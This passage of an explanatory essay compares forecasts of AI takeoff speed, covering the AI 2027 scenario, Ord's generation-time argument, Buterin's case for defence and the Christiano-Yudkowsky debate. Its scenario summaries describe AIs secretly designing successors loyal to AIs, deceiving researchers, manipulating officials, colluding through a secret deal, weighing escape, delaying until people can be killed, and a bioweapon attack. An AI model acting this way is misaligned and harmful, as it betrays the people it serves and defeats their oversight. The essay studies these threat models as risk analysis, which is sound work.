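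Tom Davidson, the researcher whose earlier takeoff model measured the share of tasks AI can do, uses a similar ratio of gains to work. Above 1, progress accelerates by itself; below 1, it doesn't. The estimates have fallen over time:

| Estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Davidson, 2022 | 2 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Davidson, later work | 1.2 |
| Lifland's median settings, December 2025 | 0.8 |

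The units differ slightly, so small differences between rows don't mean much. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who expect most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work rather than research, had already argued that the ratio was probably near or below 1. They thought that even if it started above 1, it would soon fall, and the explosion would end before efficiency had grown tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed in April 2025, but Lifland's later median is closer to Erdil and Barnett's view than to his own earlier one.

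That median is very uncertain. In 38% of the model's simulations, better taste alone was enough for each doubling of the AI R&D multiplier to take less time than the last. In 17%, the doublings sped up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project estimated M by combining surveys about the best and median researchers with data on how quickly AI had passed through the human range at other skills. Lifland said that hardly anyone outside the companies has studied how AI's research taste improves, although researchers could now begin to measure it.

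### What a takeoff in hours would need

The model's equations can also answer a question about Yudkowsky's kind of takeoff: if progress does accelerate by itself, how fast must it already be going for the whole thing to take hours? Call the starting growth rate of software efficiency g. When M is greater than β and the number of chips stays fixed, the time until the curve becomes vertical is:

time = 1 ÷ ((M − β) × g)

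Suppose that M is 0.65, which makes the doublings speed up about as sharply as in AI 2027. Suppose also that human researchers alone would triple software efficiency in a year, so that g is 1.1 per year without AI help. An AI that speeds up research at the start then gives these times:

| Speed of research at the start, compared with humans alone | Time until the curve becomes vertical |
|---|---|
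| 5 times | 6.5 months |
| 25 times | 40 days |
| 250 times | 4 days |
| 2,000 times | 12 hours |

A real takeoff would reach superintelligence somewhat before the curve became vertical, so these times are slightly too long, but this error is small compared with the differences between the rows. A 12-hour takeoff would require software efficiency to grow by more than a quarter in the first hour, at a stage when research in AI 2027 is going five times as fast as it would with humans alone.

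Even with a larger M, such as 2, five times the human pace would still lead to a takeoff of more than a month. Acceleration alone doesn't shorten a takeoff from months to hours. For that, the AI would need an enormous initial advantage, such as the sudden discovery that Byrnes expects or the thousands of idle computers in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario.

In the model, takeoffs tend to be faster when the superhuman coder arrives sooner. Kokotajlo isn't sure that this is right. He thinks that if AI takes longer to reach that milestone, companies will have far more chips by then, and the first methods to reach it may waste most of their computing power. An AI that removed the waste could improve extremely quickly.

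### The time it takes to build the next AI

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each discovery made the AI smarter at once. In practice, a company usually has to train a new model, which can take months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, treats this as one of two major obstacles, along with the fixed supply of computing power for experiments. It argues that a company could work around both. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so a company could use some of its gains to train the next AI sooner instead of making it smarter.

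In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to get from one AI to an improved one. He shows that if the generation time never falls below some minimum, the curve of AI progress can never become vertical, however large the improvements are. This is because only a finite number of generations can fit before any given date, and each can improve the AI by only a finite amount.

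The curve becomes vertical only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and so double their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

If generation times shrink more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit and the curve never becomes vertical. Nobody expects a real AI to go through infinitely many generations, but the example matters because many models, including those behind AI 2027, use equations in which any growth faster than exponential must eventually become vertical. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential for as long as it lasts without ever becoming vertical.

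His argument counts much more strongly against a takeoff in hours than against one in months. Suppose the first generation takes 90 days, each later one takes 70% as long, and none can take less than a week. Ten generations would take about 297 days. Without the one-week minimum they would take 292 days, so the minimum makes almost no difference to a takeoff of nine or ten months. But it would rule out a 12-hour takeoff, because even one generation would take at least a week.

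To improve itself within hours, an AI would need changes that don't require a new training run. It could rewrite the software around the model, which controls what tools the model uses and how it plans its work. Ord says each cycle of such rewriting can take only seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. The AI might get further if it could directly edit the numbers inside its own network, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that installs a better memory algorithm. The case for a takeoff in hours now depends largely on whether such improvements can go far without retraining.

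Ord thinks growth in an intelligence explosion will most likely accelerate at first, as AI takes over more of the research and the time between AI generations falls. When that time can't fall much further, growth becomes exponential, though still very fast, and it finally slows as the AI approaches some limit, which might be well short of the best intelligence possible. Ord points out that recent AI has learned a great deal from tasks with answers a computer can check. Even unlimited computing power might not make an AI superhuman at tasks without such answers. This casts doubt on the assumption that skill at AI research will mostly carry over to everything else.

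Ord doubts that measurements could show whether such an explosion had begun. If monthly growth in some measure of AI ability rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, the growth would be faster than exponential, but that wouldn't show that the curve would become vertical, or even that the acceleration would last. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, since a fall from months to weeks would be an important warning.

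None of this makes a takeoff safe. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, it would still produce a decade of progress every year.

### Current estimates

The AI 2027 team now expects a slower takeoff than it did in April 2025, mainly because of a new way of estimating whether improvements in AIs' research taste can speed up further improvements. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 38% chance that going from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes no longer than AI 2027's median of about a year.

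The AI Futures Project now usually measures takeoff from the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's coding staff but doesn't have to be 30 times as fast or as numerous. This milestone is easier to reach, so the same takeoff looks longer when measured from it.

| Estimate | From automated coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Model with Lifland's settings, December 2025 | 26% chance of under 1 year, 43% of under 3 years |
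| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 years |
| Lifland on AXRP, 2026 | median of 2 years, with about a 20% chance of more than 10 |

Lifland expects a faster takeoff than his model gives, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on the rest of the economy. AI could design better chips and help build more of them. This takes longer than improving software, but a year or more might be enough for it to matter. Companies with huge numbers of AI researchers could also turn to research that needs fewer chips. Kokotajlo makes a similar adjustment, and a researcher who discussed the model with the team reported his median as a year and a half. Kokotajlo (2026) said in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the team tentatively planned to revise its forecasts every quarter.

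Lifland also gave AXRP a median of about 15 months for the first part of this interval, from automated coder to AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Such AI is close to what most people mean by AGI. Subtracting this from his two-year median for the whole interval suggests, roughly, that he expects the part from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year. So even after the revisions, a takeoff as Bostrom defines it would probably last months in his view, although he takes much longer ones seriously.

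In July 2026, six authors including Kokotajlo and Larsen released the group's next scenario, AI 2040, which describes a decade-long takeoff. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they propose to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). The economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

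Kokotajlo presents AI 2040 as a proposal, not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. The takeoff in AI 2040 is slow because governments hold it back, so the scenario gives no reason to expect a slow takeoff if they don't.

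## AI 2027: robots, weapons and nanotechnology after superintelligence

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' AI 2027, an AI called Agent-5 becomes superintelligent in December 2027, but it runs only on computers that people can still switch off. Its predecessor, Agent-4, secretly designed it to gather power for the AIs instead of serving OpenBrain, the company that owns them both. Agent-5 then turns its intelligence into physical power, which takes much longer than becoming superintelligent did.

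The scenario splits into two endings in October 2027. Researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The vote is six to four in both endings, in favor of carrying on in the "race" ending and of slowing down to reassess in the "slowdown" ending.

### The race ending

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult it directly, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it makes itself indispensable instead. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

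In 2028, Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises weapons to counter them within a few months. The generals are uneasy about taking people out of the decisions, but they accept. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for the high pay, and Agent-5 tells them through phones and augmented-reality glasses exactly what to build. Some of the factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the capacity is used to expand production further. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

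By 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones and missiles that are much harder to intercept. They agree to end the arms race by replacing both AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which they expect to serve both countries. But the two AIs have already made a secret deal, and Consensus-1 serves them instead. Late in the year, the zones become so crowded with robots and factories that governments open more zones around the world.

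By early 2030 the robot economy has filled these zones too, along with large parts of the ocean. For about three months it expands around the places where people live. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its drones kill the few survivors.

The takeoff lasts nine months, and the attack comes about 30 months after superintelligence. If the takeoff had lasted only hours and everything after it had still taken 30 months, the attack would have come in about September 2029. That would cut the roughly 39 months between the first superhuman coder and the attack by less than a quarter.

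### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds AIs whose reasoning researchers can read. The company reaches superintelligence in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending, with an AI that does what its makers want.

The physical build-up in AI 2027 starts in February 2028, when the AI is already better than top human experts at nearly everything. American factories make about a million cars a month, so Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and can pay for the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. It expects to make a million machines a month by the middle of the year. In the race ending, production reaches a million robots a month only at the end of 2028, although the AI becomes superintelligent sooner. The two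 figures may not count the same things, since the earlier one includes vehicles and assembly-line equipment, but the difference suggests that the dates are approximate.

By May the new robots match or exceed human dexterity in most kinds of movement. Fusion power and cures for many diseases arrive in 2029, and in 2030 the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government without bloodshed. The robots multiply quickly in both endings, so human survival depends on the goals of the AI that directs them, not on how fast they multiply.

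### How fast robots could build robots

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain the build-up in an appendix, starting with the Second World War, when the United States and other countries switched car factories to making tanks and aircraft. In the scenario, superintelligences convert existing factories to make robots, which help build better factories, which then make better robots. This continues until the robot economy is as large as the human one and needs its own mines and power stations.

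AI 2027 assumes the conversion goes about five times as fast as it did in the war because the management is much better. Hundreds of thousands of superintelligences can watch workers through their phones, tell them which part to install where, and stay on the line with every supplier. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They doubt this claim and say they would have forecast much faster growth if they had taken it at face value.

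After the conversion, growth depends on how long the robot economy takes to double. The appendix offers several comparisons:

| What grows | Time to double |
|---|---|
| The human economy today | about 20 years |
| The fastest-growing countries | sometimes under 10 years |
| The special economic zones, if they had to supply themselves | about 1 year |
| A car factory, making its own weight in cars | under 1 year |
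| Plants and insects | sometimes weeks |
| An imagined alga designed by a superintelligence | half a day |

In AI 2027, the zones double in less than a year because they can buy what they lack from the human economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues say economic growth speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly 30 times, which would mean a doubling every seven or eight months.

The comparison with a car factory comes from a rough calculation about Tesla's plant in Shanghai. The plant makes about 750,000 cars a year at two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate the plant's weight by comparing it with the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has a little over half the floor area. If the plant weighs as much per square foot, it weighs about 590,000 tons and makes its own weight in cars in under five months.

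But a factory that makes its own weight in cars hasn't made another factory. It buys steel, chips and electricity from outside, and an economy that copies itself must also copy the steelworks, chip factories and power stations. Suppose these weigh five times as much as the car factory. At the same output, the whole system would take about 28 months to make its own weight, even if machine tools were as easy to make as cars. Superintelligent designers could probably improve on this a lot, so a doubling time of a year is not absurd, but the car factory is weak evidence for it.

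The robot numbers also look small for what happens in 2030. If production starts at a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every year, the zones will have made about 32 million more robots by mid-2030. If it doubles every seven and a half months, they will have made about 46 million. The world has more than three billion human workers, though the comparison isn't exact, because robots can work day and night and much of the robot economy consists of machines that stay in one place. Still, the robot economy seems to need another big acceleration during 2029 to fill large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this is possible and stress that all of these growth rates are hard to predict.

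### Nanobots as an emerging technology

Nanotechnology has no role in the takeover, and the text of the two endings never mentions it. Agent-5 gains power by giving good advice, lobbying and running factories, and Consensus-1 attacks with biological weapons and drones.

Nanotechnology does appear in the graphics beside the text. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that the scenario lists nanobots as an "emerging technology" by 2030, along with Dyson swarms, which are huge numbers of satellites that collect the sun's light. The scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, as well as mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind onto a computer. Nanobots therefore emerge at least two years after superintelligence and at about the time of the attack, when the AI no longer needs them to win.

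This date is neither very early nor very late compared with the guesses in earlier sections. A programme of 60 successive experiments would fit into 30 months if each took about two weeks. titotal guessed that the work would take at least 60 years at the pace of 2023, so it would fit into 30 months only if the AI sped it up at least 24 times.

The imagined alga in the appendix is closer to the self-copying machines that Drexler and Yudkowsky wrote about than anything in the story. A superintelligence would design it to be indigestible and to double twice a day, and it would cover the surface of the ocean after two months. Other designed organisms would turn it into useful products and supply floating factories with them. Starting from one cell a hundredth of a millimetre across, covering the ocean would take about 82 doublings, or six weeks, if the alga never ran out of iron or anything else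 it needed. Whether this counts as biology or nanotechnology, it would give an AI the same advantage, an industry that grows without human suppliers.

AI 2027 treats very fast self-copying technology as possible but leaves it out of the main story, saying only that the robot economy might eventually work this way. If such technology arrived soon after superintelligence, most of the robot factories would be unnecessary, and the 30 months could shrink to a few months.

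### Why the AI waits

The AI 2027 authors have no strong view about how long the AI should wait. On AXRP, Filan pressed Lifland for a reason for the delay and suggested that its length must depend on something other than the AI's intelligence, perhaps the time needed to build all the physical things it wants. Lifland agreed that this was the basic logic. In the scenario, an "intelligence explosion" takes place in 2027, and an "industrial explosion" follows in 2028 and 2029.

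Building time is only part of the explanation, because Consensus-1 also waits longer than it has to. Lifland admitted that it is a little awkward for the AI to be very confident that people won't take back control but not yet confident that it could survive without them. Some people argue that every year of delay puts a few more galaxies permanently out of reach, which would be a reason to hurry, but he thought this loss was too small a fraction of the total to matter. A solar flare or an asteroid might also upset the AI's plans, though he did not seem to think this likely enough to make it act sooner.

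The 30 months therefore include both time spent building and time added by caution, and *AI 2027* doesn't specify how much of each. An AI that expected people to discover its plans might act much sooner. Lifland described another scenario, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, in which an AI attacks before it can fully support itself and then makes deals with the surviving humans. That would be riskier, but the AI wouldn't have to wait for a complete robot economy.

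An AI that no longer needs people may still decide not to kill them. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, and said that many of his coauthors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He thought that keeping people alive would take very little of an AI's resources. It might slow the AI's industry slightly, and the AI could move everyone to Antarctica if they were in the way. An AI that cared about people even a tiny amount might accept that. He also mentioned a more speculative possibility, that the AI might spare people as part of an implicit bargain with aliens who care about them. People who were spared would still have lost control of their future, so a takeover and the killing of everyone are separate forecasts, and a takeover is more likely.

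### Too slow or too fast

Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario will think this build-up far too slow, because a superintelligence that could go from a parcel of proteins to nanotechnology in days would have no reason to spend two years managing construction workers. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly accept this point. They compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and they are not attached to this particular route. But they say their story would lose much of its value if it simply assumed the AI would find a way to win. Readers can check whether a car factory could make robots, but not whether a superintelligence would discover something nobody has thought of.

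This is a good reason to write about robots, but it limits what we can learn from the story about timing. If AI 2027 uses robots because readers can follow the steps, its 30 months show how long a takeover that readers can understand might take, and an AI with better ideas could be quicker.

Other critics think the story is too fast. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a sceptical view in which a shortage of computing power slows AI research, while building factories and satisfying regulators slows AI's effect on the economy. If both obstacles are serious, AI and the economy improve each other gradually over decades. AI 2027 rejects the first obstacle, arguing that better researchers can get more out of the same chips.

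The order in which these obstacles are removed matters because, if AI research doesn't have to wait for new factories, superintelligence arrives while the economy still looks ordinary. The AI that then has to build the factories is already far more capable than any human manager. In AI 2027, governments also remove most of the regulations by creating the special zones. Only the physical work remains, such as pouring concrete and installing machines. Better management can reduce mistakes and idle time, but some steps, such as waiting for concrete to set, still take time.

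Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a blog review of AI 2027, doubts that an AI could become superhuman at everything inside a laboratory, with hardly any experience of the outside world. Its example is Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, which began about 20 years ago and has improved its cars mainly by observing how they behave on real roads. When Waymo rented a car park in San Francisco for its idle cars, they started honking at one another in the middle of the night. Apparently nobody had foreseen this problem, which appeared only when many of the cars were in one place.

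The review is mostly about the takeoff, but the problem would be at least as serious afterwards. An AI that had learned to run factories in simulations would start running real ones in 2028 and have thousands by the end of the year. The review also cites a rule of thumb from the Google engineer Jeff Dean that a large computer system generally needs a new design every time it grows a hundredfold. If robot factories follow a similar rule, going from 10,000 robots a month to a million would require one redesign, and filling parts of the ocean would require more.

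Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, have answered some of these objections. Lifland argued that working on big programming tasks would teach an AI how to approach a large project and when to give up on a bad idea, and that this judgement would carry over to other jobs. When the reviewer warned that everything takes longer than expected, Kokotajlo replied that this was just the well-known planning fallacy, and that the AI 2027 forecast already allows for unexpected delays. According to a footnote on robots in the scenario, the AIs still need real-world testing, but much less of it than human engineers would, because they have excellent simulations and because by 2027 several companies have built large fleets of robots that supply data.

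The footnote is reasonable, but it makes the fast build-up depend partly on an industry that people have to create first. If those fleets were small when superintelligence arrived, the AI would have to gather the data itself. Neither AI 2027 nor its critics can say how long that would take. A delay of two or three years is easy to imagine, and it would roughly double the time before the AI could do without people.

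### Buterin's argument for defence

Buterin accepts, for the sake of argument, that technology will advance as quickly as in AI 2027, but he objects that only one side seems to benefit. In the scenario, the leading AI has almost godlike powers by 2030, while everyone else defends themselves about as well as people do today. He finds this hard to believe, given that cancer and ageing were cured the year before.

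Better air filters and ventilation might cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter, he suggests. Devices that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can isolate, might cut it to a third of what remained. Strengthening people's immune systems might divide it by another 1.5. Together:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Where nobody is immune, a person with measles typically infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or fewer, so an outbreak would stop growing. Buterin's figures are guesses, and they assume that each measure works as well in combination as it does alone. But they describe fairly ordinary technology, and he thinks a world with nanobots could do much better. Nanobots could also monitor for unfamiliar viruses everywhere, which would make a secret attack harder. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with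 factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

He does not claim that people would win. A biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and these measures would not stop insect-sized drones. He argues that deterring an attack is much easier than winning, because an AI that already holds a comfortable position might not attack if it thought the attack could partly fail. This fits well with Lifland's explanation of the delay, since an AI that waits years to be sure of success should be easier to deter than one that has to gamble.

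The plan works only if Consensus-1 doesn't already control the people or AIs who run local defences, can't hack all of those defences, and hasn't convinced everybody that defence is unnecessary. Buterin is more optimistic than most experts about preventing hacking. He expects that software developers will eventually have AIs that find every serious flaw before a program is released, which would leave attackers with little to exploit. If millions of superintelligences can't write secure code, he says, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as AI 2027 describes. To protect people from persuasion, he wants them to have their own AIs, loyal to them, which would check what a more powerful AI tells them.

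All three conditions fail in the race ending. China's AI, the second-strongest, installs no filters because it is also misaligned and has joined the conspiracy. By the end of 2029, a single AI runs the defences of the US and China and advises both governments. People have the technology to protect themselves but no trustworthy AI to help them use it, and hardly anyone thinks they need protection.

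The disagreement is therefore largely about how many independent AIs there will be and whether any of them will be on our side. Lifland told AXRP that the authors now think a close race between several companies is more likely than the story suggests, which supports Buterin's case. He also thought other AIs might watch for one that had gone rogue, but he was unsure how far different companies' AIs would have the same faults. Three misaligned AIs might cooperate against people, and even if all three were loyal, the government might rely on one company and let it crush the others.

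The length of the build-out also matters because someone has to manufacture and install the sensors and filters. AI 2027 allows 30 months for this. If a superintelligence had nanotechnology a few days after an overnight takeoff, its rivals would have no time to catch up, and nobody would have installed any defences. Buterin says that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. His argument is much stronger against a slow build-out with several competitors than against Yudkowsky's scenario, and he acknowledges that it becomes more convincing the longer AI takes to arrive.

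### Taking over without nanotechnology

Readers of Byrnes's essay "Foom and Doom" argued in the comments about whether a superintelligence could take over without nanotechnology. One view was that it would depend on human logistics for a long time, and the other was that money, hacking and persuasion could be enough within weeks.

AI 2027 suggests that both could be right, because an AI could control people before it could do without them. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027, and people lose their last plausible chance of stopping it within weeks, at about the end of December, when it still has no robots of its own. It becomes independent of human workers only about two years later. Until then, it needs people as a government needs farmers and electricians, who could bring the country to a halt but rarely do.

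Agent-5 does the kind of lobbying that companies already do, because Kokotajlo and colleagues are not sure that even a superintelligence could talk an ordinary person into anything. They say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist. It can succeed with ordinary skills because it is useful, officials are afraid of falling behind China, and many important people already believe that it is safe.

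The AI in AI 2027 also never escapes from the company. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that an escaped AI would have few chips to run on, since the leading companies control most of them, and people might catch it or unite against it. If it stays, it can influence the company and later the government, and keep using their computers. Escape would make more sense for an AI that couldn't shape its successor, because the company would soon replace it with one that had different goals.

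A takeover by hacking and bribery might be quicker, but it would make it harder to build a robot economy afterwards. The factories in AI 2027 are built quickly because governments suspend regulations, investors spend trillions of dollars and millions of people want the work. An AI that had visibly seized power could expect sabotage and strikes, and would have to rely on people who wanted to stop it. It might take far longer than two years to become independent, and any failure at a power station or chip factory before then could be fatal to it.

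Nanotechnology would let an AI avoid this choice. Without it, an AI that wants to get rid of people must first spend months or years having them build the machines that will replace them.

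## A takeoff over years: Christiano's view compared with AI 2027

In AI 2027, the economy changes beyond recognition only after superintelligence exists. Paul Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the economy over several years before superintelligence arrives. In 2018 he proposed a test to distinguish the two views, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

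If output doubles in T years, its average growth is 2^(1/T) − 1 a year:

| Time for output to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the world today) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A "slow" takeoff is therefore very fast by ordinary standards. The 19% is only an average, so growth need not hold at that level for four years. If it went 6%, 12%, 24% and 48%, output would slightly more than double over the four years. Growth of 96% the following year would still fall just short of a one-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as slow. It would not count as slow if growth went from 3% a year to 3,000% without spending any time near 30%, which is how Christiano describes the fast view.

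Christiano measures takeoff by economic growth rather than by the time from AGI to superintelligence, so we can't compare his four years directly with AI 2027's nine months.

### Why slow means earlier

For a given date of superintelligence, a slower takeoff gives AI larger effects in every year before that date. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040. If the takeoff is fast, 2039 looks much like today, but if it is slow, the economy may already be growing by 50% a year in 2039, with AI running a large part of it.

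Yudkowsky thought this was misleading because it doesn't say when superintelligence arrives. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so counting from today, they expect the largest effects later than Yudkowsky does. Both points are correct, because Christiano is comparing two worlds that reach superintelligence in the same year, while Yudkowsky is comparing what two groups of people believe.

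Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse superintelligence would be almost as useful. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. So by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, their rivals and the world's armies should have systems nearly as good. Christiano grants that nuclear weapons are a large exception, but thinks most technologies follow this pattern.

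He makes a similar argument about self-improvement. AI's contribution to AI research should grow until it equals the human contribution. AI will then be improving things about as fast as people do, so he expects the next doubling of its impact to take about a year, not weeks. He says human culture overtook biological evolution when it became as fast as evolution, not when it was already infinitely faster. If some system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an earlier one could probably have done it in a month and would have got there first.

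### The 2021 debate

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then argued about it in an online chat (both are in Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. If the AI then consumed the solar system in a few days, and this counted as a doubling of output, he was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before it.

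He thought GDP was a poor measure of AI progress, because regulation and slow adoption would keep most of AI's effects out of it. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time was spent getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. The same goes for houses, aircraft and self-driving cars. An AI that wants to kill people doesn't need a permit, so AI progress that has barely affected GDP could still be enough to destroy the economy.

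Yudkowsky also rejected the inference that a "slightly worse" technology is "almost as useful", because a technology can improve gradually while its results change suddenly. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything, rather than carry out 95% of a takeover.

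Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what chimpanzees show about takeoff speed. Humans separated from chimpanzees about seven million years ago, a small part of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. In a comparison it admits is forced, Astral Codex Ten scales this to the history of AI research, which began in the 1950s, and gets about one year from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI. Since a chimpanzee-level AI would hardly double world output, this would be a fast takeoff. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make a huge difference to both. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and would not leave such an easy gain unused. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees still show that a small change to a mind can open up many new abilities at once, whether or not anyone is looking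 for it.

Christiano said that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, power lines and everything else that goes into data centres. Some governments might forbid this, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. He expected companies' annual spending on AI research to rise from about $10 billion at the time to trillions of dollars before anyone built anything like a Dyson sphere. Sudden jumps are easier in a neglected field than in one that has already received that much investment. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, seemed like a sudden advance partly because a large team had moved into a field of small projects.

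Yudkowsky thought the money might go to the wrong approach. The Wright brothers' aeroplane came from a tiny part of transport research, and an AI built on an unpopular idea could likewise improve very quickly while everyone else invested in something different. He allowed that superintelligence might come from the most crowded part of the industry, and that somebody might even be able to know this in advance, but he thought anyone who claimed to know it had a lot to explain.

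I think Christiano is more convincing about investment and Yudkowsky is more convincing about GDP. I doubt that a valuable and well-known line of research would stay neglected while companies had trillions of dollars to spend. But an AI could easily become dangerous several years before hospitals and planning offices had learned to use its predecessors.

Christiano also said he would expect a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were prevented from doing so, and then one day changed their minds. The progress they had held back could then come all at once.

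### Davidson's estimates

In January 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to replace these analogies with a model. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson ranks AIs by the effective computing power used to train them, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. He estimates how many times more effective computing power it would take to train an AI that can do 100% of jobs, weighted by their economic value, than one that can do 20%. His estimates range from ten to a billion, and he gives the most weight to values near 10,000.

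How quickly developers cross that gap depends on several feedback loops. According to the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, better AI attracts more investment and speeds up the design of cheaper hardware, and both help to pay for still better AI. Better AI can also improve the algorithms directly. For example, suppose that by the time AGI exists, doubling the quality of AI software takes four million researcher-years, and the computers that trained the AGI could run about 100 million copies of it. Dividing the first number by the second gives a doubling time of about two weeks, though the slides allow a month.

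That assumes the copies rarely have to wait for anything. Davidson therefore borrowed a formula from economics in which the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest, and set it using past cases of machines replacing workers. His best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from 20% of jobs to 100%, and then one to 12 months to reach superintelligence. The second step is short because he expected AGI to make software research more than ten times as fast. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, so it would then double in about five weeks.

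The model's dates now look too late. It predicted that investors would start taking AI seriously in about 2034, and its median date for AI that could do every job was 2043. The durations are harder to check because people disagree about whether AI can already do 20% of jobs.

Davidson's model is a leading example of the gradual view, but its last stage is about as short as AI 2027's. The two camps differ mostly about the years before AGI.

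### Is AI 2027 a slow takeoff?

AI 2027 doesn't give yearly figures for world output, so we have to infer how it would do on Christiano's test. For late 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a stock market up 30% on the year, a difficult job market for junior programmers and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington. These are signs of a boom, but not of an economy about to double. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, has AI automating most of the economy by about 2029.

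The following growth rates are invented, but both columns would fit this story:

| Year | Earlier acceleration | Later acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3% | 3% |
| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 20% | 10% |
| 2029 | 60% | 40% |
| Output at the end of 2029, compared with the start of 2026 | 2.04 times | 1.63 times |

If output more than doubled in 2030, the middle column would narrowly pass Christiano's test, at least counting in calendar years, and the right-hand column would fail it. So AI 2027 could be a slow takeoff on a literal reading.

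But it would pass for the wrong reason. In the middle column, nearly all the extra growth comes in 2028 and 2029, when superintelligences are already running the factories. Christiano's point was that the world would be transformed *before* superintelligence. Output would have had to grow by 19% a year from the start of 2024 to double by December 2027, and it didn't. AI 2027 is therefore a fast takeoff in the sense he cared about. It is still very slow compared with Yudkowsky's version, because it takes nine months, or about 6,600 hours.

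AI 2027 is arguably closer to Christiano's view. Its AIs improve step by step, and weaker versions are on sale well before the strongest ones exist. AI makes OpenBrain's research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, twice as fast by the end of that year and three times as fast in January 2027. In the debate, Christiano imagined an AI that doubles the speed of AI research, followed by a second doubling six months later, a third three months after that, and so on. If this pattern continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into the 12 months after the first. AI 2027 also takes about a year to get from doubled research speed to superintelligence. Christiano was illustrating an idea, not making a forecast, but AI capabilities grow in very similar ways in the two stories.

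Christiano's view and AI 2027 differ in how much the rest of the world has changed by then. Even perfectly smooth progress can be over before most businesses have reacted to it.

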